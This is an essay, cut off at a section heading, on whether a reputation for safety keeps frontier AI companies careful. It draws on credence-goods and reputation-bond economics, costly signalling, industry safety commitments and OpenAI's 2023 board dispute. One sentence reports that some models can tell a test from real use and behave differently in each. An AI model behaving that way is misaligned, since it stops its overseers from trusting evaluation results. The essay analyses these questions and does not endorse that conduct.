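# A reputation for safety as a company asset: what it earns and what it risks

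## What a safety reputation is and how it is built

A company's safety reputation is what outsiders believe about how careful it is, whether or not the belief is true. Several AI developers have worked to earn a good one, and at least one counts it as a commercial asset. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026 and told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its "safety-focused positioning" attracts customers. The filing also listed that positioning as a risk, warning that the company's views on safety could bring closer scrutiny and harsher regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

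Customers may choose a company for reasons other than its reputation for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in the AI race in June 2026 and credited the lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Even if a reputation for safety does attract customers, it may be undeserved or may not change how the company behaves.

### Why buyers and officials depend on it

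Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying, and can judge a wine after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer may be unable to judge even after using the product. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that later writers have used the term in two ways. Some apply it to services like car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the replaced parts. Others apply it to goods like organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but observe neither what they got nor the benefit of it.

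Customers cannot check much of AI safety for themselves. A hospital that buys a language model can check whether the model summarizes patient records accurately, but it cannot see how well the developer guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) or whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compared buyers of AI to people trying to evaluate aviation software. They thought AI was harder to evaluate because even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Buyers could wait and count the failures after release, but that is a poor plan if a failure is irreversible. Regulators also lack information about how safe a product is, so their rules may be too strict or too lax. The company may lack this information too, and can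 be sincerely overconfident about its own product.

Testing has improved since 2019 but has not closed the gap. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by international experts, found that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

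Older industries have dealt with this problem by having someone else check the product. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) recalls that no homeowner could tell safe wiring from a fire hazard by looking, so in 1894 insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark told buyers which products to trust. A certified toaster design stayed certified, but a model's grade holds only until the developer retrains the model, and Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. A reputation appeals to buyers who have little else to go on, in large part because it attaches to the company and so outlasts any single version of the product.

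Dulleck and colleagues tested how well reputation works in markets of this kind in an experiment with 936 people playing sellers and customers. The seller learned whether the customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, then chose which to supply and what to charge. The customer did not know which was needed. The experimenters varied whether the seller was liable for an inadequate treatment, whether the customer could verify which treatment the seller had supplied, whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed. They found that liability made a crucial difference, while being able to recognise the seller made little.

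The result applies only partly to AI. Each customer in the 2011 experiment knew only their own dealings with a seller, whereas journalists and researchers pool what they learn about an AI company. That ought to make reputation stronger, although in an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, on goods whose quality buyers do discover after purchase, sharing all sellers' records with all buyers had no effect beyond that of each buyer's own experience. But reputation should be weaker when buyers want protection against a rare catastrophe, because they usually learn nothing about whether it works, while the customers in the 2011 experiment at least learned whether the treatment had worked.

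### Two meanings of safety

"Safety" covers both reliability for the customer and the protection of everyone else from catastrophe. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who has a reason to pay for better ones, but also pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people outside the sale.

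Reliability is much easier to sell than the safety of strangers. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) models a market in which users cannot judge an AI system before they commit to it but learn its quality through use, as they would with a chatbot that gets invoices wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes, but does not show, that the businesses using a model, rather than its maker, bear the cost when it gives unqualified advice or produces abusive replies. Where that is true, a business has a selfish reason to want a careful supplier, but this gives it no particular reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

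Anthropic's marketing treats reliability for customers and safety for the public as one thing. In a sales sheet on safety and security, Anthropic presents its research into the safety and inner workings of AI as a way to keep the technology reliable for enterprises. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because businesses value trust and reliability. There probably is some overlap, because a model that does what its operator intends is both more useful and less dangerous. But some measures that could protect the public would also reduce a company's performance or revenue. Askell and colleagues give the examples of limiting the speed of self-driving cars and declining to build a facial recognition product. Evidence that customers pay for reliability therefore doesn't show whether anyone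 pays for protection against catastrophe.

### The companies and their materials

The dispute mostly concerns three frontier AI companies, meaning companies that build the most capable general models of their time. According to Fortune, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in part because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has made safety more central to its identity than either of the other two has.

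OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worked there when they warned that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Google, so its safety reputation is one part of the reputation of a much larger business. In June 2026, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios.

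Companies build a reputation for safety partly through safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, secure, release or hold back their products. The most detailed of these is usually a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to the company's Transparency Hub, a web page updated in July 2026, the policy ties stronger safeguards to defined thresholds, which now cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. In December 2025 Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and other rules. Once a law requires a framework, a company can set itself apart only through commitments that go beyond the legal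 requirements.

Companies also make promises jointly. The best known are the eight commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, whose text Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke down in detail. Seven companies signed in July of that year, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

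- have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
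- research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- apply AI to major social problems and help people understand the technology.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so that the promises would also apply to firms behind the frontier. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. They carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of monitoring them.

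The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are narrower and in one respect tougher. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, set limits for severe risks, and hold back a model if the company could not bring its risks below those limits. However, each company sets its own limits. Anthropic lists several of its practices as responses to the Seoul commitments: its Responsible Scaling Policy, its work to identify risks, internal and external testing, sharing risk information with governments and other companies, and its public reports.

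A company also builds a reputation for safety through the reports it publishes. Anthropic issues a system card with each new family of models, describing the model's abilities, known limitations and safety test results. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report that explains whether it thinks it should continue developing and deploying its systems. Published research builds reputation in a similar way, and Anthropic releases studies of interpretability (how a model works inside) and alignment (whether a model's aims match its makers' intentions).

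Delaying or restricting a release does more to build a safety reputation than publishing a document, because the company gives up sales or speed. In 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, off the general market. It gave access to launch partners for defensive security work, and then to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

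Companies can send a similar message through their governance structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to weigh the public benefit named in its charter alongside its shareholders' returns. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. How much protection this gives is debatable. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

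Public warnings can also build a safety reputation, because a seller who speaks ill of the product can seem unusually candid. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about existential risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company has made before going public, but Mowshowitz concluded from the same pages that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

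### Who is listening

Customers can provide revenue. Staff bring scarce skills, and they can leave or protest if they stop believing in the company. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that technology workers had already shown how much they care about the social effects of what they build. Investors supply capital, and Anthropic needs a huge amount of it. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by October 2026. The public decides whether to use the products and, through elections, how much AI development to tolerate. Governments can offer contracts and listen to the company when they write the rules.

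A company has several safety reputations at once, and the same act can raise one and lower another. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some people will have admired the refusal. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

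### Four ways it can fail

Outsiders often treat every disappointment as a broken promise, but the cases differ in what they reveal about a company.

A claim may have been false when the company made it. Wang and colleagues describe the simplest form, in which a firm announces that it is taking part in a voluntary scheme and then changes nothing.

Perhaps more often, a company keeps only part of a promise. It does the easier part, or interprets vague wording in its own favor. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the average signatory had promised the White House, though companies may have done more than they disclosed.

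A company may also withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment that could have required it to pause, and replaced it with goals that it will publish and grade itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* relays chief science officer Jared Kaplan's explanation to Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The article accepts this logic, and also that Anthropic made the change openly. Withdrawing a promise this way makes the company's next one less valuable, because outsiders have learned that competition can lead the company to abandon it.

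A careful company can still have an accident, because neural networks fail in ways their makers cannot always foresee. One accident is therefore weak evidence of negligence, and a long run without accidents is also weak evidence of care if the accidents that matter most are rare.

These cases can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because they don't know what a company's leaders said in private or what they intended. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capability, then releasing models that did. If the leaders never meant it, they deceived people. If they meant it and changed their minds, they withdrew a promise. If they never quite said it, their listeners may have inferred a promise that wasn't made.

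People draw three conclusions about safety reputations. The most favourable is that a safety reputation brings a company money, talent and political goodwill, and that having so much to lose gives the company good reason to stay careful. Others answer that safety promises should be trusted only as far as outsiders can check them, since a careless company can publish the same words as a careful one. The harshest critics think that safety branding misleads, because it draws trust and skilled people to companies that are racing to build what they warn about.

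## The view that a safety reputation pays and keeps a company careful

The best-known defenders of this view run Anthropic. In 2024 Dario Amodei told an audience in Washington that the company works hard to make its models safe and reliable, and that "we don't see that as being in conflict with having the best model," CIO Dive reported. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, went further in an interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). She said "it's actually really good for business to be safe" because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which avoid risk and don't want a model that makes more things up.

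She has also compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. A film of a dummy flying through a car window is alarming, but people may be more willing to buy the car if they learn that the carmaker then improved it.

People who hold this view claim that a safety reputation earns a company money and that the company will stay careful to keep that reputation. Anthropic's leaders mostly argue for the first claim, and economists have made the best argument for the second.

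### The race to the top

Dario Amodei wants AI companies to compete to build safer systems, which he calls a race to the top. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of his position, he fears a race to the bottom, in which companies compete to release products as quickly as possible and ignore the risks.

The race to be safer starts when one company adopts a safe practice that nobody has required, and bears the cost. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Dario Amodei in the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* what he would tell a cynic who thought Anthropic's mission was all marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had paid a team to study the inner workings of models for about four years before the work had any commercial value, and had published the results for others to use. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, it had also held back the first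 version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to set off a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences."

On this view, customers reward a company for being careful. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales sheet from the time of its Claude 3.5 models, promises buyers fewer public relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. It presents the Responsible Scaling Policy as something a customer can build its own AI strategy on. Amodei thinks selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers would. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. Kahn thought Claude was winning business customers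 largely because it did their work better, so it's impossible to tell from Anthropic's sales alone how much anyone pays for safety.

Rivals notice the success and copy the practice. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic was the first company to publish a scaling policy and that the others followed within a few months, though he granted that Anthropic sometimes follows them. The order of events fits his account but doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the others to act. Governments were also pressing the same companies for safety commitments, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, so the companies might have written similar policies anyway.

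Finally, lawmakers see several companies following the practice and staying in business, which makes it hard to argue that the practice is unworkable. They can then require it of companies that would never have adopted it voluntarily. California's AI law roughly fits this pattern. It makes developers of powerful models disclose what they are doing to prevent catastrophes, which the leading companies had already begun to do. Anthropic endorsed the law. Daniela Amodei thinks the market pushes companies toward such practices even without a law, because Anthropic is setting "minimum safety standards just by what we're putting into the economy."

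Anthropic still held to the plan in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public, though some prominent safety researchers had broken with the company by then. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said Anthropic had set out to prove that caution and profit can go together, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete." On this account, commercial success is part of the safety plan, because rivals would have no reason to copy a careful company that went bankrupt, and its failure would make lawmakers more hesitant.

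### Reputation as a bond

The race to the top explains why a company might make a safety commitment, but not why it would keep the commitment once breaking it became profitable. Economists answer that a valuable reputation works like a bond, a sum of money that someone deposits and forfeits if they break their word.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a company keep a promise about quality if its managers cared only about money and no court could enforce the promise. They assumed that buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but that if a company cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and stop buying from it.

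This punishment isn't enough by itself, because under perfect competition the price only just covers the cost of making a good product. An honest company therefore earns nothing extra and loses nothing when its customers leave. Klein and Leffler concluded that a company will keep its promise only if the price is far enough above the costs it could recover by leaving the business. The extra income over time must be worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. They likened the extra payment to "protection money" that buyers pay to make the seller keep its promise.

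High prices attract competitors, but they can't win customers by charging less, because informed buyers would realise that a company with low prices has too little to lose. They compete instead by spending on things that would become worthless if they lost their good name, such as signs and advertising. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. Anthropic's early research and delayed first release might also count as collateral, to the extent that their commercial value depends on customers' continued trust.

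*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) added the cost of building a reputation. A new company has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn of their quality. It later recovers this cost through the reputation premium, the extra income a company earns because others trust it. The premium also has to be large enough to stop the company from cutting quality and keeping the savings before buyers notice.

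A simple version of the argument fits in one line. A company keeps its promise if

q × m / r ≥ s

Here m is the yearly reputation premium, and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which the company marks down money for each year it waits. A premium of m every year forever is worth m / r today. Outsiders discover a breach with probability q, and the company then loses the whole premium permanently. The breach saves the company s, which includes any income it gains by releasing a product sooner.

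Suppose the premium is $200 million a year and the discount rate is 10%, so the reputation is worth $2 billion. Breaking a promise to finish a long series of safety tests would save $1.2 billion. If discovery is certain, the company would lose $2 billion to save $1.2 billion, so it keeps its promise. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected loss is only $1 billion, so the company breaks its promise. At 60%, the expected loss equals the saving, and the company is indifferent.

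Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers were certain to discover a breach. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), an earlier version of Shapiro's paper, found that uncertain discovery has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If buyers have an even chance of noticing a breach, a discount rate of 10% has the effect of one of 20%. The company in the example would then need a premium of $240 million a year to stay honest, rather than $120 million.

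Klein and Leffler point out that a company with rising demand needs a smaller premium to keep it honest, because more of its income lies in the future. If the $200 million premium grew by 5% a year, the reputation would be worth $4 billion, and the company would keep its word as long as the chance of discovery was at least 0.3. The argument is therefore stronger for fast-growing AI companies. Anthropic, for example, expected to end 2025 with revenue running at close to $10 billion a year, according to Kahn, more than ten times what it took in during 2024.

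### What a faster race does to the bond

A faster race raises s, the saving from breaking the promise, because a company that stops to test loses more customers when its rivals are close behind. If s rises from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, the company in the example keeps its promise only if the chance of discovery is at least 0.9. If s is above $2 billion, the company breaks its promise even if discovery is certain.

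Daniela Amodei described something like this at Stanford. She said safety and revenue had been completely aligned "until pretty recently," but models were now improving so fast that "the tension is about time." Telling customers they had to wait for Claude Mythos Preview was uncomfortable, she said. Anthropic made them wait anyway, but it had already withdrawn its pause commitment, citing its competitors' progress. Under the bond model, such a promise becomes harder for a company to keep as its rivals speed up.

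The amount a company saves by skipping safety tests also varies from month to month. Cabral's *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (2005) uses a model of lending to show that such swings make trust harder to sustain, because trust has to hold even when the gain from breaking it is largest. Suppose a company's reputation is worth $2 billion, and skipping its tests would save $500 million in an ordinary month but $3 billion in a month when a rival is about to release a better model. The company could build up a long record of kept promises in ordinary months, but that record would be weak evidence of whether it would still run the tests when a rival's release was near.

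Supporters of the race to the top can reply that it is meant to solve this problem. If rivals adopt the same tests and waiting periods, a company that waits loses fewer customers, and s falls. A law has a similar effect. Shapiro found that a higher minimum standard reduces what a company can gain by cutting quality, so a smaller premium is enough to keep it from doing so.

He also found that raising the standard lowers the value of companies' existing good reputations. In this model, a company known for safety therefore gives up some of its advantage by asking for stricter rules. But the model assumes that every company has the same costs, and in practice a law might burden smaller rivals more than the company that asked for it.

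### When a name changes hands

If a reputation is an asset, its owner can sell it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a company's only asset is its name and customers cannot see when the name changes owner. Good names sell in this market, and bad companies are always among the buyers. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad newcomers buy because they have no other way to get a good name, while good newcomers can earn one by doing good work.

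Hakenes and Peitz found that outcomes are better when customers can see the sale. Their example is a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. A bad doctor who bought it would soon lose the patients who bring in the most money, while a good one would keep them. Good doctors therefore outbid bad ones for the best practices, and the patients are right to stay. This works because patients can tell after one treatment whether the new doctor is any good. Customers of an AI company could see that it had a new owner but not that the owner had relaxed its security. A careless owner would then keep as many customers as a careful one, and could afford to bid more because it spent less on safety.

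Being able to sell a name also affects how its current owner behaves. An owner close to retirement normally has little reason to protect a reputation. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, found that a market for names gives old owners as much reason to work hard as young ones, because they can expect a better price for a better name. The drawback, according to Marvel and Ye (2008), is that when companies can sell their trademarks, the successful ones earn smaller premiums while still in business and collect the rest at the sale. If the owners of an AI company rely on a sale for their reward, they have a strong reason to look careful until the sale goes through, and less reason to worry about a breach that would come to light later.

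Control of AI companies has changed before. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups and kept the DeepMind name (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*); both changes were public.

Control can also shift without a sale. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 and has more than 5,000 now. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. All seven founders were still there in December 2025, which is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot see whose views prevail inside the company. A gradual change like this is therefore closer to the hidden sales in Tadelis's model than to the sale of a doctor's practice.

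### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of this research, concludes that how well reputation works depends largely on how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how quickly they learn, how much the seller values future business, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. AI companies have a great deal of future business to protect, but it is less clear that their customers would learn of a breach, or care about one that harmed only other people.

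**Repeated dealing.** Business customers pay for AI continually, and Dario Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic releases a new model every three to four months. Many also use several suppliers. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for one product and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for others. Customers like these could quickly move their business if they lost trust in a supplier.

A reputation might not keep a company careful if future sales stop mattering to it. Klein and Leffler show that no price premium is large enough if everyone knows when a company will make its last sale. The company would cheat on that sale, so buyers would refuse to pay extra for it. The company would then have no reason to be honest on the sale before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. Amodei expects AI to surpass humans, and a company that thought its next model would decide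 the AI race might not care much what customers thought of it afterwards.

Defenders can answer that nobody knows the end date, and Klein and Leffler agree that a premium can still work in that case, but the uncertainty weakens it. If there were a 10% chance each year that the premium would vanish whatever the company did, the $2 billion reputation in the example would be worth only $900 million, and the company would break its promise even if discovery were certain.

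Customers quickly notice when a model invents facts, but they may never learn that a company skipped a safety test. Shapiro's 1980 paper gives safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after a purchase. But Rogerson found in *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983) that good companies still end up with more customers when buyers judge quality imperfectly, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. This helps with faults that appear occasionally, but customers have no reason to be dissatisfied with a protection against catastrophe that has never been needed.

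Even when customers see a failure, they may not know whether to blame carelessness or bad luck. Cabral points out that no seller would survive if buyers left forever after one failure, so it makes sense for them to come back after a while. But this forgiveness makes the bond smaller. In the example above, customers would have to withhold the premium for almost ten years to make a $1.2 billion breach unprofitable, even if they were sure to discover the breach.

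Anthropic's defenders reply that the company makes its own failings easier to find. It publishes its models' limits and the ways people have got around their safeguards, which was Daniela Amodei's point about crash tests. Employees can also speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, drew news coverage around the world and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Outside audits could make failings more likely to be discovered.

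The safety that Daniela Amodei says businesses want is mostly reliability for the customer. Defenders reply that the same safeguards often protect everyone. Kahn reports that many business customers think it is harder for users to get Claude to reveal company secrets, produce hate speech or explain how to make a bioweapon. A bank does not want its chatbot to do any of these things, and its caution also benefits strangers.

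Delaney and colleagues think that a good safety reputation probably helps an AI company attract customers and talented staff, but that some kinds of safety research improve a reputation more than others. They sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about making better use of human feedback, and established methods of this kind make chatbots less likely to offend people. None was about the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other, and Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentive to study these risks to grow much. The companies may also have done research they did not publish.

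Employees, as well as customers, can reward a company for protecting strangers. Kahn found that Anthropic's mission had helped it keep staff when Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. If employees will turn down such offers to work for a company they consider careful, their loyalty is part of m, and the company could lose that loyalty if they stop believing it is careful.

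The bond can't be worth more than the company, however many people contribute to it. A company that stood to lose $2 billion would have the same financial reason to prevent an accident that did $2 billion of harm as to prevent one that did $2 trillion.

Klein and Leffler assumed that managers care only about money, to see what markets could do without honest people. This assumption probably makes their model too pessimistic about some companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticised Anthropic for concentrating on possible future catastrophes and neglecting the everyday errors of its chatbots. If she is right, Anthropic has put effort into a kind of safety that its customers have less reason to pay for.

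Dubach gives another example in *Two Anthropics*. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it offered Dario Amodei the job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach takes this as a sign that Amodei believed in safety and wasn't merely using it as a brand. His refusal is some evidence of that, although he may also have expected to do better by staying at the company he had founded. Leaders who are willing to lose money to keep a promise can be trusted further than the formula suggests, but only while they remain in charge.

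## The view that safety promises are worth only what outsiders can check

The bond model explains why a company might keep a promise, but customers also have to decide whom to trust before any company has broken one. Some people trust safety promises only as far as outsiders can check them. They pay little attention to the wording and look for acts that a careless company would not copy.

### What makes a signal believable

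The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence assumed that education costs productive people less, in effort as well as money, and showed that education can then reveal who is productive even if it teaches nothing. In his example, employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to everyone else, so an applicant gains 1 by being believed productive. Each unit of education costs productive people 0.5 and everyone else 1. If employers ask for 1.5 units, productive people get the education because it costs them 0.75, which is less than they gain, and the others don't because it would cost them 1.5.

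If employers asked for only half a unit, everyone would get it and employers would learn nothing. If they asked for three, nobody would. A costly signal, an act that shows a hidden quality because a company without that quality would find it too expensive to copy, therefore has to meet this condition:

cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company

A published promise usually fails to show that a company is careful about safety. Writing a safety framework takes only some staff time, and a careless company can do it about as easily as a careful one.

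Suppose that being believed is worth $2 billion to an AI company, the same as the reputation in the earlier example. The company could try to earn that belief by holding back a finished model for six months. If the delay costs $1.5 billion in lost sales, both a careful company and a careless one gain by waiting. If it costs $2.5 billion, neither will wait for the sake of its reputation. As long as both would lose the same amount, outsiders can't use a delay to tell which company is careful.

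A careful company may have a reason to wait besides its reputation. Suppose a six-month delay costs $2.5 billion, and the company's leaders would give up $800 million for the extra time to look for faults. The delay then costs them $1.7 billion on balance. If a reputation for safety is worth more than that but less than $2.5 billion, the careful company waits and the careless one doesn't. The delay is good evidence of care because the reputation alone wouldn't cover its cost.

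This is awkward for Daniela Amodei's claim that being safe is good for business. If careful conduct were always profitable, careless companies would copy it for the money, so it would prove nothing about a company's motives. Supporters of the race to the top might not mind, since the public is safer whatever the motive. But motives matter once the conduct stops being profitable, for example when a rival is about to release a better model.

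An outside audit is harder to copy because the result depends on what the company does. Suppose an audit costs $100 million in fees and staff time, and a company that fails it misses out on the $2 billion and also loses $1 billion of existing business. A careful company has a 5% chance of failing by mistake, so its expected cost is $250 million. It accepts the audit because that is well below the $2 billion it could gain. A careless company refuses because its 80% chance of failing raises the expected cost to $2.5 billion, which is more than it could gain.

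With these numbers, the audit separates careful companies from careless ones only if auditors have more than about a 63% chance of catching a careless company. If they caught only half of the careless companies, the expected cost to a careless company would fall to $1.6 billion, and it would apply for the audit too.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this kind of reasoning to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University, and they wrote mainly for policymakers who worry that governments and companies will misread each other's intentions. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, and CSET lists four ways of creating that price:

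- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment in front of an audience, such as a promise to test and evaluate AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as when a company agrees to sustained verification of its AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. One example is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

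CSET's list sorts signals by when the sender pays, while Spence's condition concerns whether a careless sender would pay more than a careful one. A signal can therefore be on the list and still be weak evidence of care. A testing laboratory, for example, costs a careless company as much to build as it costs a careful one. Once the money is spent, the laboratory also gives the company no extra reason to act on an unwelcome result.

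A public promise ties a company's hands only if its audience will punish the company for breaking it. Anthropic's pause commitment was a signal of this kind until the company withdrew it. A company that expects to withdraw a promise without being punished risks little by making it.

Installment costs are probably more informative about a company that is changing. A company that loses interest in safety can benefit for years from the reputation of a laboratory it built earlier, but if it has to submit to a new inspection every few months, outsiders will notice when the inspections stop.

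Anthropic's research into the inner workings of models looks like a reducible cost, meaning one that later benefits can offset. Funding this research was better evidence of care before it had any commercial value than it is now, because a careless company might also fund research that customers find useful.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared what two AI companies had done beyond making public statements. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4, and Anthropic had held back Claude until another company released a similar product. They found the delay the more convincing signal and treated it as an installment cost, because Anthropic could not recover the revenue it gave up. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, their paper also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that its release may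 have started.

Anthropic's delay may be weaker evidence than the paper suggests. A careless company would have lost the same sales by waiting. Anthropic also may not have known how much it was giving up, since even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed as it did. Bajekal (2023) reported in *CEO of the Year 2023* that OpenAI's staff called the launch a "low-key research preview." But Anthropic had little reason in 2022 to expect customers to reward it for waiting, so the delay is hard to dismiss as marketing.

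### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Toner was a director of OpenAI as well as a researcher at CSET, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon reprimanded her for the paper. He told colleagues in an email that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight" and was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis but told the board she wished she had phrased some of it better.

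Altman then tried to push Toner off the board. Two people familiar with the discussions told Bajekal that he had told one director that another wanted Toner to go immediately, which was untrue. In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors to get rid of her, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). A person familiar with Altman's side conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate the board.

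The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, a few weeks after the paper came out. Bajekal's sources said that Altman's response to the paper was one of several incidents that convinced four directors they could not trust him, but that the paper itself had not prompted the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

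OpenAI's board was a hand-tying signal. Altman told a conference in June 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Outsiders could confirm that the board had this power, but they could not know that the power would fail the first time the directors used it.

The directors also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Toner said they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there had been "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." If directors who could dismiss the chief executive struggled to check what he told them, a customer reading a safety framework has much less chance of checking the company's claims.

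Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They were not neutral, since they had lost a fight with the company, as Hetzner noted. But their complaint that managers controlled what the board knew does not depend on who was right about Altman.

### Looking past the promise

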